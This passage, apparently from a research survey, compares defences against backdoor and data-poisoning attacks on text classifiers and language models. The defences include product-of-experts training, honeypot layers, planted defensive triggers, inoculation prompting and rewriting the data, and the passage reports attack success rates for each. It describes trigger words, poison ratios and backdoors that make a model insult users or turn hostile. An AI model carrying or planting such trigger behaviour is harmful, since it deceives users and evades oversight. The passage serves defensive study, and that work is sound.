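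This is somewhat circular, because in a task with two labels, a main model that gives a label less than 0.2 has already ruled it out. If that model is also used to select the suspects, it will necessarily score perfectly on them. Graf, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, point out a related problem when the weak model learns only one of several triggers. The suspects will then all contain that trigger, and the defence will look excellent even though the other backdoors survive. They therefore also check how many suspects each setting produces, since an unusually low number may mean that the weak model missed something.

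### DPoE's results and what happened in a re-run

Liu and colleagues tested DPoE on BERT-base with word, sentence and syntactic triggers, and with a mixture in which each poisoned example contained one of the three, chosen at random. The poison ratio was 5% for the word and sentence triggers and 20% for the syntactic triggers and the mixture. The table shows the ASR without a defence and with DPoE using R-Drop. Clean accuracy is averaged over the four attacks.

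| Dataset | Word | Sentence | Syntax | Mixture | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.8% → 6.1% | 99.8% → 12.6% | 95.8% → 23.0% | 96.8% → 12.7% | 90.4% → 90.3% |
| OffensEval | 99.8% → 7.6% | 100% → 6.1% | 98.6% → 5.0% | 98.9% → 5.9% | 82.5% → 84.4% |
| AG News | 100% → 0.9% | 100% → 0.8% | 99.8% → 11.3% | 99.9% → 10.1% | 94.4% → 92.7% |

On SST-2 and OffensEval, these ASRs are about as low as those of a model trained on clean data. The result for the mixture is the most impressive, because the best of the four detection methods compared left an ASR of 49.6% on SST-2 and 32.9% on OffensEval.

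DPoE also worked on Llama-2-7B, where the ASR was between 7% and 20% on SST-2 and between 0% and 9% on OffensEval, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.5 points. The ASR was exactly 0% twice, which is a little suspicious, since even a sound model makes some mistakes. Poisoning makes the target label more common, and if the weak model learns that imbalance too, the main model may avoid the label in general.

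A year later Graf, Liu and Chen, two of whom had developed DPoE, reimplemented it as a baseline for their own method. They used the same model, remedy for noisy labels and poison ratios, and added a style trigger at 20%. Here are the ASRs on SST-2.

| Defence | Word | Sentence | Syntax | Style | Mixture of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 100% | 95.6% | 86.4% | 94.8% |
| DPoE, original experiments | 6.1% | 12.6% | 23.0% | not tested | 12.7% |
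| DPoE, re-run | 9.3% | 12.5% | 90.6% | 85.1% | 34.6% |
| Nested PoE | 7.2% | 9.0% | 40.0% | 61.3% | 26.0% |
| Nested PoE without pre-training | 8.1% | 4.1% | 12.9% | 81.1% | 19.7% |

DPoE again stopped the word and sentence triggers, but this time it failed against the syntactic trigger and did nothing against the style trigger. The syntactic backdoor also survived on TREC (87.2%), a set of questions sorted by type, but not on OffensEval (7.9%). Graf and colleagues don't explain why their results differ from the original figures. The most likely cause is the settings, because both teams chose them with a substitute test set. If so, this procedure can select settings that leave a backdoor almost intact.

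### Several weak models instead of one

Graf and colleagues' Nested PoE replaces the single trigger-only model with four. A small gating network weights the four models for each example, and their weighted log-probabilities replace log b in the formula. One weak model can then specialise in odd words while another learns sentence structure.

The defender prepares each weak model by inserting a trigger of some type into part of a small clean dataset and training the model to tell altered examples from unaltered ones. The trigger only has to be the same type as the attacker's, so training on one meaningless word should help with another.

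Nested PoE improved on the re-run of DPoE in every test, sometimes by a wide margin. On TREC, it cut the ASR for the syntactic trigger from 87.2% to 4.2%. But the weak models were trained on every type of trigger in the main tests, which gives the defender information about the attack that a defender is not supposed to have. Even with one weak model trained to detect style, the style backdoor still had an ASR of 61.3% on SST-2 and 28.8% on TREC, though only 0.6% on OffensEval.

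The practice also doesn't always help. Without it, the attack success rate for the syntactic trigger fell from 40.0% to 12.9% on SST-2 but was 99.8% on TREC. Graf and colleagues suggest that skill with one trigger transfers unevenly to others of the same type. A defender couldn't tell in advance whether to use the practice. Using four weak models also roughly doubles the compute needed for fine-tuning.

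### A honeypot on the lowest layers

In security, a honeypot is a decoy that draws attackers away from the real system. Tang and colleagues attach one to the first layer of a pre-trained model. The honeypot has only one transformer layer and a classifier, so it has access to words and phrases but little of the sentiment. The full model, with its own classifier at the top, learns the task.

The honeypot trains with a loss that favours examples it already predicts well. If f is the probability it gives to the correct label (correct according to the training data, that is), the generalised cross-entropy loss is

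L = (1 − f^q) / q, with q = 0.5

The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by f^q, which is √f here. An example with f = 0.99 keeps 99.5% of its ordinary gradient, and one with f = 0.2 keeps 45%. The honeypot therefore concentrates on whatever is easy to learn, which at layer 1 is mostly the trigger.

Its loss then determines which examples the main model learns from. For each example x, the method computes

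W(x) = honeypot's loss on x / main model's average loss over the last 100 steps

and compares W with a threshold c, set to 0.1. Below the threshold, the example gets a weight of 0 in the main model's training. Above it, the weight is 1.

Suppose the main model's average loss is 0.6. If the honeypot gives the label of a poisoned review a probability of 0.99, its loss on that review is 0.01 and W is 0.01/0.6 = 0.017, so the main model does not train on the review. A clean review whose label gets a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51 and a W of 0.85, so the main model trains on it at full weight. A very easy clean review, with a probability of 0.95, has a W of only 0.086 and is left out too. W rises as the main model's average loss falls. At an average loss of 0.2, the easy review's W is 0.26 and the main model trains on it again. At 0.05, the main model would also train on the poisoned review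 again, unless the honeypot had by then given its label a higher probability.

The honeypot also needs to train on its own before the main model starts training. When it did so for 200 steps, the finished model still had an ASR of 100% for a word trigger on SST-2. With 400 steps, the ASR was 8.64%. Training the honeypot alone for longer did no harm, so a cautious defender can give it a full pass over the data, as Tang and colleagues did in their main experiments.

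Those experiments used RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned for ten epochs. OLID in the table is the same collection of tweets as OffensEval. Accuracy is again averaged over the attacks, first without a defence and then with the honeypot.

| Dataset | ASR: word | ASR: sentence | ASR: syntax | ASR: style | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.6% | 7.7% | 22.9% | 20.9% | 94.4% → 93.2% |
| IMDB | 5.6% | 6.6% | 22.7% | 19.4% | 93.8% → 93.2% |
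| OLID | 11.5% | 4.8% | 28.4% | 29.2% | 85.1% → 83.3% |

Without a defence, every attack success rate (ASR) was above 99%. In the same SST-2 tests, moderate fitting reduced the ASR to 16% for word triggers and to between 52% and 61% for the other triggers. The honeypot worked slightly better on larger models, with an average ASR of 12.7% for RoBERTa-large on SST-2. It also resisted several adaptive attacks that Tang and colleagues adopted from an earlier study.

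The style result is far better than DPoE's in the re-run, perhaps partly because of the head start. DPoE trains its two models together from the first step, so the main model can begin to learn a trigger that takes longer to learn before the weak model has learned it. But the experiments also differ in poison ratio and example weighting, and neither team compared the two methods directly.

One result of the honeypot experiments doesn't fit the explanation that weighting the training examples protects the main model. Tang and colleagues also replaced the hard cutoff with a sigmoid, which gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, and the attack success rate (ASR) barely changed (6.83% instead of 6.56%). Taken literally, their formula σ(W − c) can't go below σ(−0.1) = 0.475, so every poisoned review would keep nearly half its usual influence, which should be enough to implant a backdoor.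 Either they used a steeper sigmoid than the one they describe, or something besides the weighting protects the main model.

### Is a suspicion weight a kind of filter?

Robust training is supposed to work without separating poisoned examples from clean ones, and the honeypot method fits that definition only loosely. With a hard cutoff, every review is either included or excluded at each step, so the method filters the data during training.

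The defence *SCOUT* (2025) sorts the data in an explicit step before the final model's training begins. It trains a lightweight probe model, measures how much each word shifts the probe's output, uses the scores to clean the dataset, and then discards the probe. The honeypot differs mainly in that a review excluded in one epoch can return in the next, as the easy review did above.

DPoE fits the name better. It never excludes an example, and a clean review wrongly suspected of being poisoned loses only part of its influence. But choosing DPoE's settings requires a list of suspected examples, so some sorting still takes place outside the training itself.

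The classification matters less to the film-review company than the errors, and like a filter, these methods can flag clean reviews and miss poisoned ones. Raising the honeypot's threshold lets less poison through but excludes more clean reviews. On SST-2, a threshold of 0.05 let through enough poison to raise the ASR to 34.6%, while 0.8 excluded so many clean reviews that accuracy fell to 67.1%. Values of 0.1 and 0.2 worked well on both SST-2 and IMDB, but the company could detect only a threshold that was too high.

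Reducing the influence of easy clean examples seems to do little harm to a pre-trained classifier. When Liu and colleagues trained BERT with DPoE on unpoisoned data, it was about as accurate as with ordinary fine-tuning. Presumably a model that can classify difficult reviews can also classify easy ones, such as "a wonderful film".

### Decoy shortcuts in image models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind moderate fitting, examine both kinds of error more closely in the newest version of the idea, though only for images. Their paper, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, adds a small shortcut branch that runs from the input straight to the classifier, parallel to the main network. During training, the prediction is a weighted average of the outputs of the shortcut and the main network. The defender removes the shortcut after training.

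In the first few epochs on CIFAR-10, the shortcut responded to the trigger more strongly than the main branch and was worse at the task. But the main branch's response to the trigger caught up, and with no further measures, the average ASR over five attacks was 90.8% after the shortcut was removed. A weak model that learns the trigger first is therefore not enough unless the main model is also kept from learning it later. Four additional losses prevent this by pushing the two branches' features and predictions apart and holding the shortcut to what it learned earlier. Together they cut the average ASR to 0.5%. Dropping any one of them let at least one attack succeed more than 80% of the time.

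Easy clean examples were a problem in this setting because the network is trained from scratch. With a small patch as the trigger and equal weights for the two branches, the ASR was 0% but accuracy was only 82.2%, because the shortcut kept some of what it had learned about the task. Giving the main branch 90% of the weight raised accuracy to 88.7% but also raised the ASR to 92.3%. Setting the weights separately for each image, with more weight on the less certain branch, solved this. If the shortcut already recognises an easy clean image, the main branch gets most of the weight and can also learn it. With this weighting, accuracy was about 90% and the ASR was 0%.

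The weak model's size mattered most for difficult triggers. Against an attack that uses a different trigger for every image, a weak model with one block of layers left an attack success rate of 86%, two blocks left 1%, and three left 65%. The smallest was too weak to learn the trigger, and the largest became so confident that the weighting sent poisoned images to the main branch. All three sizes worked against simple triggers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have no obvious way to find the right size, although Zhu and colleagues offer a rule that derives it from the main network's architecture.

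They argue that pre-trained language models are an easier case, because such a model already has features for the clean task and poisoned examples are distinguishable from clean ones from the start. Their experiments on pre-trained image models fit this. Even a one-block shortcut brought the ASR down to 2.7%, and larger ones brought it to about 0.1%. On a pre-trained network that Tang and colleagues had also used, ASRs were 0.01% and 0.14% with decoy shortcuts, compared with 8.8% and 10.8% with the honeypot. But style triggers survived DPoE in pre-trained BERT, so these defenses can still fail on pre-trained models.

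A model with an ASR near zero can also still misclassify poisoned inputs. In one example that Zhu and colleagues examine, the main branch avoided the target label for a poisoned image but predicted another wrong label with near certainty. This can happen because the losses that push the branches apart reward any disagreement, whether or not the main branch's answer is correct. Avoiding the attacker's label guarantees the right answer when there are only two labels, but with ten, an attacker might still be able to cause errors at will without controlling which wrong label the model predicts.

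### What would carry over to text generators

Neither DPoE nor the honeypot seems to have been extended from classification to text generation. Liu and colleagues left this to future work and expected it to need substantial adaptation. A generator predicts one token at a time, and a weak model can predict many harmless tokens confidently, such as the second half of a common phrase. Applying a product of experts to every token would make the main model learn less from those tokens as well as from the attacker's output.

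For generative models, the closest method defends against harmful fine-tuning data rather than triggers. In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (2023), the defender first trains a removable set of parameters, called security vectors, on harmful examples, then keeps them frozen but active while training the rest of the model on the user's data. The active vectors already make the model give harmful answers, so the loss on harmful examples is small and training on them changes the main weights little. The defender switches the vectors off after training. *Representation Noising* (2024), which used the method as a baseline, trained the security vector as a LoRA adapter on 10,000 harmful samples.

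This method uses the same logic as DPoE, with an adapter as the weak model, but the adapter has to learn the unwanted behaviour in advance from known examples. That is feasible for harmful answers, which a defender can collect, but not for a backdoor whose trigger and behaviour are both unknown.

Gradient routing has the same limitation to a lesser degree. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets the developer choose which parts of a network each training example can update, so that an unwanted capability collects in one region that the developer can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) applies a variant to language models. Examples labelled as unwanted update only the removable parameters, and the model trains on the other examples with those parameters set to zero, so that it learns to work without them.

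Both methods need labels, but Cloud and colleagues found that routing localised a capability even when they applied it to only part of the relevant data. A weak model that identified only some of the poisoned examples might therefore be enough to steer the rest of the backdoor into the removable region. This would combine the two lines of work, but it remains a conjecture until someone tests it on a backdoor. Recent defences built for generators, including *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), instead plant their own triggers.

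## Changing the training data without sorting it: planted triggers, added prompts and rewriting

The defences described so far change the model or the way it learns and leave the training text alone. The film-review company could instead change its 10,000 reviews, without trying to find the 500 that the attacker poisoned. It could plant a trigger of its own, add a prompt to the examples, or have a language model rewrite them all. Researchers have tested all three approaches on text generators.

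### A trigger that the defender controls

Poison-to-Poison (P2P), which Zhao and colleagues tested alongside moderate fitting, gives the model a second set of labels that the attacker's examples never used. If the company's labels are 0 for negative and 1 for positive, it works like this:

1. Take a set of reviews about 20% to 30% as large as the dataset and add the same prompt to each. This prompt is the benign trigger.
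2. Change their labels from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3. With n labels, label i becomes i + n.
3. Train the model on these altered reviews together with the original dataset, poison included.
4. In use, add the benign trigger to every incoming review, let the model answer only 2 or 3, and translate the answer back.

The poisoned reviews link "cf" to label 0. If the benign trigger reliably makes the model answer 2 or 3, that link should do no harm. A text generator has no list of labels, so the defender puts a fixed prefix before the desired output instead.

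The idea comes from image classification. Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, proposed a method called PDB, in which the defender also plants a trigger and adds it to every input. PDB relabels the altered examples in a reversible way, for instance by shifting each class to the next, and reverses the shift after the model answers. A summary or a solution to a maths problem has no "next class", so Zhao and colleagues looked for a version that also works for models that generate text.

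The tests of P2P used the same two models, Qwen-3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, and the same six attacks as the tests of moderate fitting. Without a defence, every ASR was at least 92%. The table shows the ASRs with P2P.

| Trigger | Qwen: SST-2 | Qwen: AG News | Qwen: CR | LLaMA: SST-2 | LLaMA: AG News | LLaMA: CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 6.0% | 1.5% | 11.6% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 9.9% |
| Fixed sentence | 3.6% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 17.4% |
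| Syntax | 12.1% | 0% | 15.7% | 10.7% | 0% | 17.1% |
| A prompt used as the trigger | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Several strings in different parts of the prompt | 13.8% | 1.9% | 17.4% | 9.1% | 1.6% | 19.7% |
| Several types of trigger on one example | 7.2% | 0.7% | 13.6% | 9.3% | 0.9% | 12.8% |

For the word and sentence triggers on SST-2, these figures are close to the models' error rate on clean reviews. On the customer reviews in CR, some are about twice the clean error rate, so part of the backdoor may have survived there. Clean accuracy never fell by more than about three points.

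For text generation, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-R1 instead of LLaMA. On arithmetic word problems, where the attacker wanted the model to answer "0.1", P2P reduced the ASRs of five attacks from 85–94% to 0–0.8%. On summaries of radiology reports, it reduced the ASR from 95.6% to 0.2% on Qwen-3 and from 91.4% to 1.2% on DeepSeek-R1, with little change in summary quality.

### How much the restricted labels contribute

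Step 4 makes the classification results hard to interpret because it can hide an intact backdoor. Suppose that for a glowing review containing "cf", the model assigns probabilities of 0.90 to label 0, 0.07 to label 3 and 0.02 to label 2. Without the restriction, it would answer 0, as the attacker intended. If it may only answer 2 or 3, it answers 3, which is correct.

A formula in the analysis by Zhao and colleagues separates the effect of the training from the effect of the restriction:

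ASR = αε + (1 − α)β

Here α is the share of triggered inputs that the model answers with a new label, ε is how often such an answer means the attacker's target, and β is how often an answer with an old label does. The restriction sets α to 1, so the ASR equals ε. Suppose ε is 6% and the old backdoor works perfectly, so that β is 100%. Without the restriction, the ASR would be 6.9% if the model used the new labels 99% of the time, so the restriction would make little difference. If the model used them only half the time, the ASR would be 53%.

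Zhao and colleagues report neither α nor a run without the restriction, so it is unclear how much of the drop in ASR on classifiers comes from the restriction. The generation results suggest that the training lowers the ASR considerably by itself, because a generator can write anything and the ASR still fell below 2%. But if an attack counted as successful only when the output was exactly "0.1", the added prefix would cause successful attacks to be counted as failures, and the paper doesn't explain how the scoring treats the prefix.

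The accompanying proof doesn't show that P2P stops the attack. In the proof, the ASR approaches zero because the model answers with the new labels, which the attacker never targeted. But label 2 means "negative", and the proof that P2P preserves accuracy relies on converting it back to 0. A model that answers 2 to a positive review is therefore still giving the answer the attacker wanted.

Whether that happens depends on where the altered reviews come from. Zhao and colleagues say in one place that they were generated by a language model or collected online, and in another that they were sampled from the suspect dataset. With 2% poison, a 20% sample of the 6,920 SST-2 reviews would contain about 28 poisoned ones, which would teach the model to link the attacker's trigger to label 2. Lelle planted a reliable backdoor in a rank-16 adapter with 25 examples. The low attack success rates therefore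 suggest that the altered reviews were clean, in which case P2P requires about 1,400 trusted reviews, compared with a hundred for MuScleLoRA. The untrusted data would still be useful, since training on the altered examples alone lowered accuracy on AG News by 8.5 points.

P2P also protects only those who use the benign trigger. The model was also trained on the original poisoned reviews, so the backdoor will presumably still work if someone obtains the model and leaves out the benign trigger.

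### Merging the attacker's trigger with the defender's

MB-Defense, from *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, is meant to remove the backdoor rather than bypass it. Its developers, Kim and Lee, first plant their own triggers, whose effects inside the model come to resemble those of the attacker's trigger. They then train the model to remove the effects of their own triggers, and expect this to remove the attacker's backdoor too.

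In the first stage, they fine-tune on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and responses, of which the attacker has poisoned 20%. They use four strings ("mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt") as defensive triggers. For each string, they replace 1% of the data with examples in which it triggers its own sequence of random words, such as "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron".

The second stage needs 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand. The defender adds each defensive trigger to each example and minimises

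L = CE(x, y) − λ log σ(π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d)), with λ = 0.1

The first term is the ordinary loss on instruction x and its proper response y. In the second, x_d is the instruction with a defensive trigger, y_d is the nonsense response, π is the probability the model gives to a response, and σ is the sigmoid function. The second term rewards the model for preferring the proper response even when the trigger is present.

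As printed, this term would be weakest after the first stage, when the nonsense response is far more likely than the proper one and the defender needs the term most. If the ratio is 0.001, the push towards the proper response is about 2,000 times weaker than it would be if σ acted on the logarithm of the ratio, as it does in similar losses. The results are good enough that the code presumably uses the logarithm.

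Kim and Lee tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each of the four attacks used a different trigger: a rare word, a fixed sentence, the syntactic template, or the style of text that GPT-4o had rewritten. The trigger made the model either insult the user or refuse to answer. GPT-4o judged the responses to 218 test instructions. The strongest of three rival defences was Fine-mixing, which replaces a random half of the model's weights with those of a clean model and then fine-tunes on the same 128 examples. The table gives ASRs for the insults and the range of clean accuracy over the four attacks.

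| Model | Defence | Word | Sentence | Syntax | GPT-4o style | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | None | 83.5% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 83.5% | 42–57% |
| | Fine-mixing | 10.1% | 41.3% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 51–55% |
| | MB-Defense | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 51–55% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 48.6% | 82.1% | 87.6% | 60.6% | 78–85% |
| | Fine-mixing | 0.5% | 2.3% | 59.6% | 0% | 85–88% |
| | MB-Defense | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77–81% |

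With MB-Defense, the refusal backdoor's ASR was at most 3.7% on these two models. The other two baselines, ONION and plain fine-tuning on the clean examples, mostly failed.

The method's advantage is clearest against the syntactic trigger. On Qwen3-8B, Fine-mixing did about as well against the other three triggers and kept more of the model's accuracy, which was 90.4% after training on clean data. Fine-mixing's drawback is that it needs a clean model, but a company in the film-review company's position already has one in the base model it started from.

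The two sets of triggers seem to merge only partly. After the first stage, the defensive triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the random words. Kim and Lee also measured how each trigger shifts Llama2-7B's final internal representation of an instruction. They found the two main directions in which the attacker's trigger shifts it and calculated how much of the defensive triggers' shift lies in those directions, then did the same in reverse. The average overlap was 25% for the insults and 37% for refusals, compared with 0.1% or less for randomly chosen directions.

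The number of defensive triggers matters a great deal. On Qwen3-1.7B, four triggers left ASRs of 0.5% or less for the insults. One trigger did nearly as well against three of the attacks, but the syntactic trigger kept an ASR of 99.1%. With six, ASRs ranged from 38.5% to 97.2%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many planted triggers teach the model a general rule that anything odd in the input calls for an odd response. That is plausible, but adding two nonsense strings can ruin a near-perfect defence, and a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't check whether this has happened to a particular model. Clean accuracy offers only a hint, at 65% to 69% with six triggers and 66% to 72% with one.

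### Training a model to point out triggers

Planted triggers can also train a model to notice other triggers. Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, defend models that reason step by step before they answer. In the attacks they consider, the trigger makes the model insert a false step, such as multiplying the correct result by 2.1. The final answer then follows from the reasoning, so a check for contradictions finds nothing. An attacker can plant this behaviour through poisoned fine-tuning data, or through worked examples in the prompt, which don't change the model's weights.

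To build their training set, Truong and Le insert one of about 50 triggers into a question and ask a clean model to point out the suspicious phrase, say it will ignore the phrase, and answer the question. They delete these instructions and keep the question, the trigger and the model's answer. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on a mix of these examples and an equal number of clean ones. About 1,000 examples in total are enough.

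Used alone, this first stage makes a model overcautious. In the test with poisoned prompts, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, raised false alarms on 13.4% of clean questions, and its clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 76.5%. A second stage corrects this with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The worse answer is a false alarm if the question is clean, and the answer with the false step if the question contains a trigger. After both stages, the false-alarm rate was 1.0% and clean accuracy was 91.7%.

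When poisoned fine-tuning had planted a backdoor, Critical-CoT reduced the rate of false steps from 84–99% to below 1% on GPT-OSS-20B, LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-14B. It could not undo other damage from the poisoning. Afterwards, GPT-OSS-20B solved 72.4% of maths problems containing the trigger, about the same as the poisoned model's 74.4% on clean problems.

It is unclear how well the method handles unfamiliar triggers. Truong and Le describe their main test triggers, the symbol "@_@" and the phrase "In arcane parlance", as unseen in training, but they also give both as examples of the triggers they trained on. They show that a model trained on maths problems can spot triggers in common-sense questions, and the reverse, but this tests new tasks more than new triggers. The method also shares a weakness with detection, because the model has to detect that a phrase is out of place before it can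 ignore it. The file paths that Hu and colleagues used as triggers would look normal to it, and Truong and Le list triggers based on topic or context as an open problem.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, the defender adds a prompt to the training examples that asks for the behaviour the model should not learn, then leaves it out when the model is in use. The method adds no trigger and changes no labels. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Inoculation Prompting* with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers picks up both habits. If every training example includes the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answers in English but still often uses capitals. Wichers and colleagues independently developed the same technique in 2025.

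The prompt works much like the weak model in DPoE. Suppose a model gives an unwanted response a probability of 0.01. The loss is then −ln 0.01 = 4.6, and training has to change the model a lot. If a prompt that asks for the response raises its probability to 0.5, the loss is only 0.69, and training has to change the model less. Tan and colleagues explain their results this way, and the explanation fits their finding that a prompt has to describe the behaviour to work. The defender needs no special loss or access to the model's internals, and can use the technique with ordinary adapters. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes runs with rank-64 LoRA in which each training example got one of three such prompts at random.

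In one test, Tan and colleagues planted a backdoor using 12,000 coding examples. Half contained a trigger and insecure code, and the other half contained secure code and no trigger. Training on insecure code can make a model hostile or harmful on subjects unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In this test, the effect appeared when the trigger was present. The researchers then trained with a prompt that described the model as malicious only when the user's message contained an unusual token. When the prompt was removed after training, the resulting model largely ignored the trigger. A vaguer prompt, which mentioned only "an unusual behaviour" in response to an unusual token, also worked. Prompts that described the malice but not the trigger were much less effective.

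The defender therefore doesn't have to know the trigger or the poisoned examples, but does have to guess what kind of trigger it is. The test didn't cover triggers like the syntactic template, where the sentence contains no unusual token. It also measured general hostility, not whether the trigger still led to insecure code. In experiments without a trigger, inoculated models lost the hostility but kept writing insecure code. The same could easily happen here, and a real attacker would probably want the insecure code.

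The behaviour can also come back in inoculated models under some other system prompts, as Tan and colleagues found. In effect, the method teaches the model to behave badly when asked, and a prompt with similar wording may be enough to trigger the behaviour.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) try to confine the behaviour more tightly. Their stratified version starts with a small set of examples that the defender knows to be clean, 5% of the data in the main experiments. The defender gives these examples varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted behaviour, and repeats the examples until they make up 25% of the training mix. All other examples get the inoculation prompt. Training thus includes direct examples of good behaviour under ordinary prompts.

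In six LoRA experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often under ordinary prompts than with plain inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the behaviour they were supposed to learn. Losing some of that behaviour had been a weakness of the original method. Dymkiewicz and colleagues cite an experiment by Wichers and colleagues in which inoculating a model against playfulness also kept it from learning empathy.

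Leaving clean examples out of the clean set does little harm, but bad examples that slip in make the unwanted behaviour considerably more common. A defender should therefore include only examples that are certainly clean, even if few remain. Repeating a clean set containing just 1% of the data still helped.

The backdoor triggers in the paper's title are the inoculation prompts themselves. No attacker planted a trigger in any of the experiments, and the data differed from those in a typical backdoor attack because the unwanted behaviour, such as flattery or dangerous medical advice, appeared in 95% of the original examples. By contrast, 95% of the reviews in the film-review company's data are clean. If the company told its model before every review to give the wrong label, the prompt would not match the label for 19 out of 20 reviews, and the model would probably learn to ignore it. When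 Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the inoculated examples with clean ones, the prompt produced the unwanted behaviour less often, roughly in proportion to the share replaced.

A conditional prompt like the one Tan and colleagues used avoids this problem, because "only when an unusual token is present" is true of both clean and poisoned reviews. It might therefore also work at low poison ratios, but so far the evidence comes from a dataset in which half the examples were poisoned.

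### Rewriting every example

The company could also pass all its reviews through another language model and train on the rewritten versions. Rewriting may drop a stray "cf" or break up an unusual sentence pattern even if the company hasn't identified it as a trigger.

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, guide the rewriter with harmless text. For each training example, their method finds the three most similar entries in a benign dataset and gives them to the rewriter, along with the training example and an instruction to remove any malicious content. The rewriter is an 8-billion-parameter model altered not to refuse requests, since a refusal would be useless as training data.

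They tested this on five attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests. The triggers included the word "BadMagic" and the phrase "Current year: 2024". They trained the models with rank-64 LoRA on datasets of 800 examples each, half of them poisoned. The table gives the average ASR over the five attacks.

| Model | No defence | Rewriting with benign examples | Rewriting with the safety instruction only | Plain paraphrasing | CROW | CLEANGEN |
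|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.5% | 31.2% | 45.9% | 50.3% | 68.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2% | 44.6% | 50.8% | 47.0% | 66.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.1% | 30.4% | 35.6% | 37.7% | 63.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.7% | 16.5% | 28.5% | 29.1% | 76.1% | 14.7% |
| Average | 74.6% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 41.0% | 68.6% | 49.0% |

CROW changes the training process so that the model's layers stay consistent under small disturbances. CLEANGEN instead works after training, replacing suspicious tokens as the model writes.

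Plain paraphrasing accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement. The instruction was only "Paraphrase the following text:", but it worked almost as well as the long safety instruction. This suggests that most of the protection comes from changing the trigger's wording, and less from making the content harmless.

The results for poison without a trigger fit this reading. Halloran and Bhatt mixed 2% harmful examples into 5,000 training examples, which raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests from 2.1% to 72.0%. Paraphrasing left the rate at 73.3%, as expected, since there is no trigger to disturb and the meaning stays the same. Rewriting with benign examples lowered it to 33.4%.

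Halloran and Bhatt also prove that the benign examples make a safe rewrite more likely. They treat the rewriter as being in either a benign or a malicious mode and apply Bayes' theorem. The odds of the benign mode are multiplied by the ratio of the retrieved examples' probability in the benign mode to their probability in the malicious mode. For example, if the odds were 4 to 1 and the ratio is 2, the odds become 8 to 1, and the probability of the benign mode rises from 80% to 89%. The proof assumes that the ratio is greater than 1, which is reasonable but is also most of the conclusion. It gives no limit on how many poisoned examples get through or on the ASR afterwards.

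An average ASR of 30.7% is still high, although some of it may not come from the backdoor. Any response other than a refusal counted as a success for the attacker, even a useless one. The Qwen models also complied with 20% to 27% of the harmful requests in a standard test before any poisoning. Some of the rest may come from triggers that survive rewriting. One of the five triggers was the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", and a faithful rewrite would tend to keep the subject of a sentence.

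Rewriting the company's reviews would not correct their labels. A poisoned review that loses its "cf" is still a positive review marked "negative". The backdoor is gone, but 5% of the labels are still wrong, and a low-rank adapter performs poorly when trained on wrong labels. An instruction to remove toxic content might also tone down the harshest reviews, and it would ruin the training data for a hate-speech classifier. Plain paraphrasing is safer for such tasks. It is also quick: rewriting the 800 examples took about half a minute when the instruction was only to paraphrase, and just over a minute with the benign examples.

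## Fine-tuning a base model that is already backdoored

Changing the training data doesn't help if the data are clean and the backdoor is already in the model. Suppose the film-review company has checked all 10,000 of its reviews, but fine-tunes a model from a public repository that an attacker has trained to answer "negative" whenever a review contains "mn". The company controls the fine-tuning and has plenty of clean data, but it has to remove the link between "mn" and "negative" without knowing that the link exists.

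### Why clean fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place

Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't directly train the model to drop the backdoor, because the loss is computed only on reviews without "mn". The gradient for the embedding of "mn" is zero in every batch, so at most weight decay (a slight shrinking of the weights) changes that embedding. Fine-tuning also alters weights that the task and the backdoor share, which may or may not break the backdoor as a side effect.

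How much of a backdoor survives fine-tuning varies a great deal. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen compare full fine-tuning with LoRA on three poisoned models, two triggers and three tasks. The attacker doesn't have the user's data and plants the backdoor with a similar dataset, such as IMDB reviews for a model that will later train on SST-2. For a word trigger on SST-2, full fine-tuning left an attack success rate (ASR) of 13.75% with RoBERTa-large but 77.63% with BERT-large. On CoLA, the grammar task, full fine-tuning never got the ASR below 98%. LoRA left an ASR of at least 84% in all eighteen tests.

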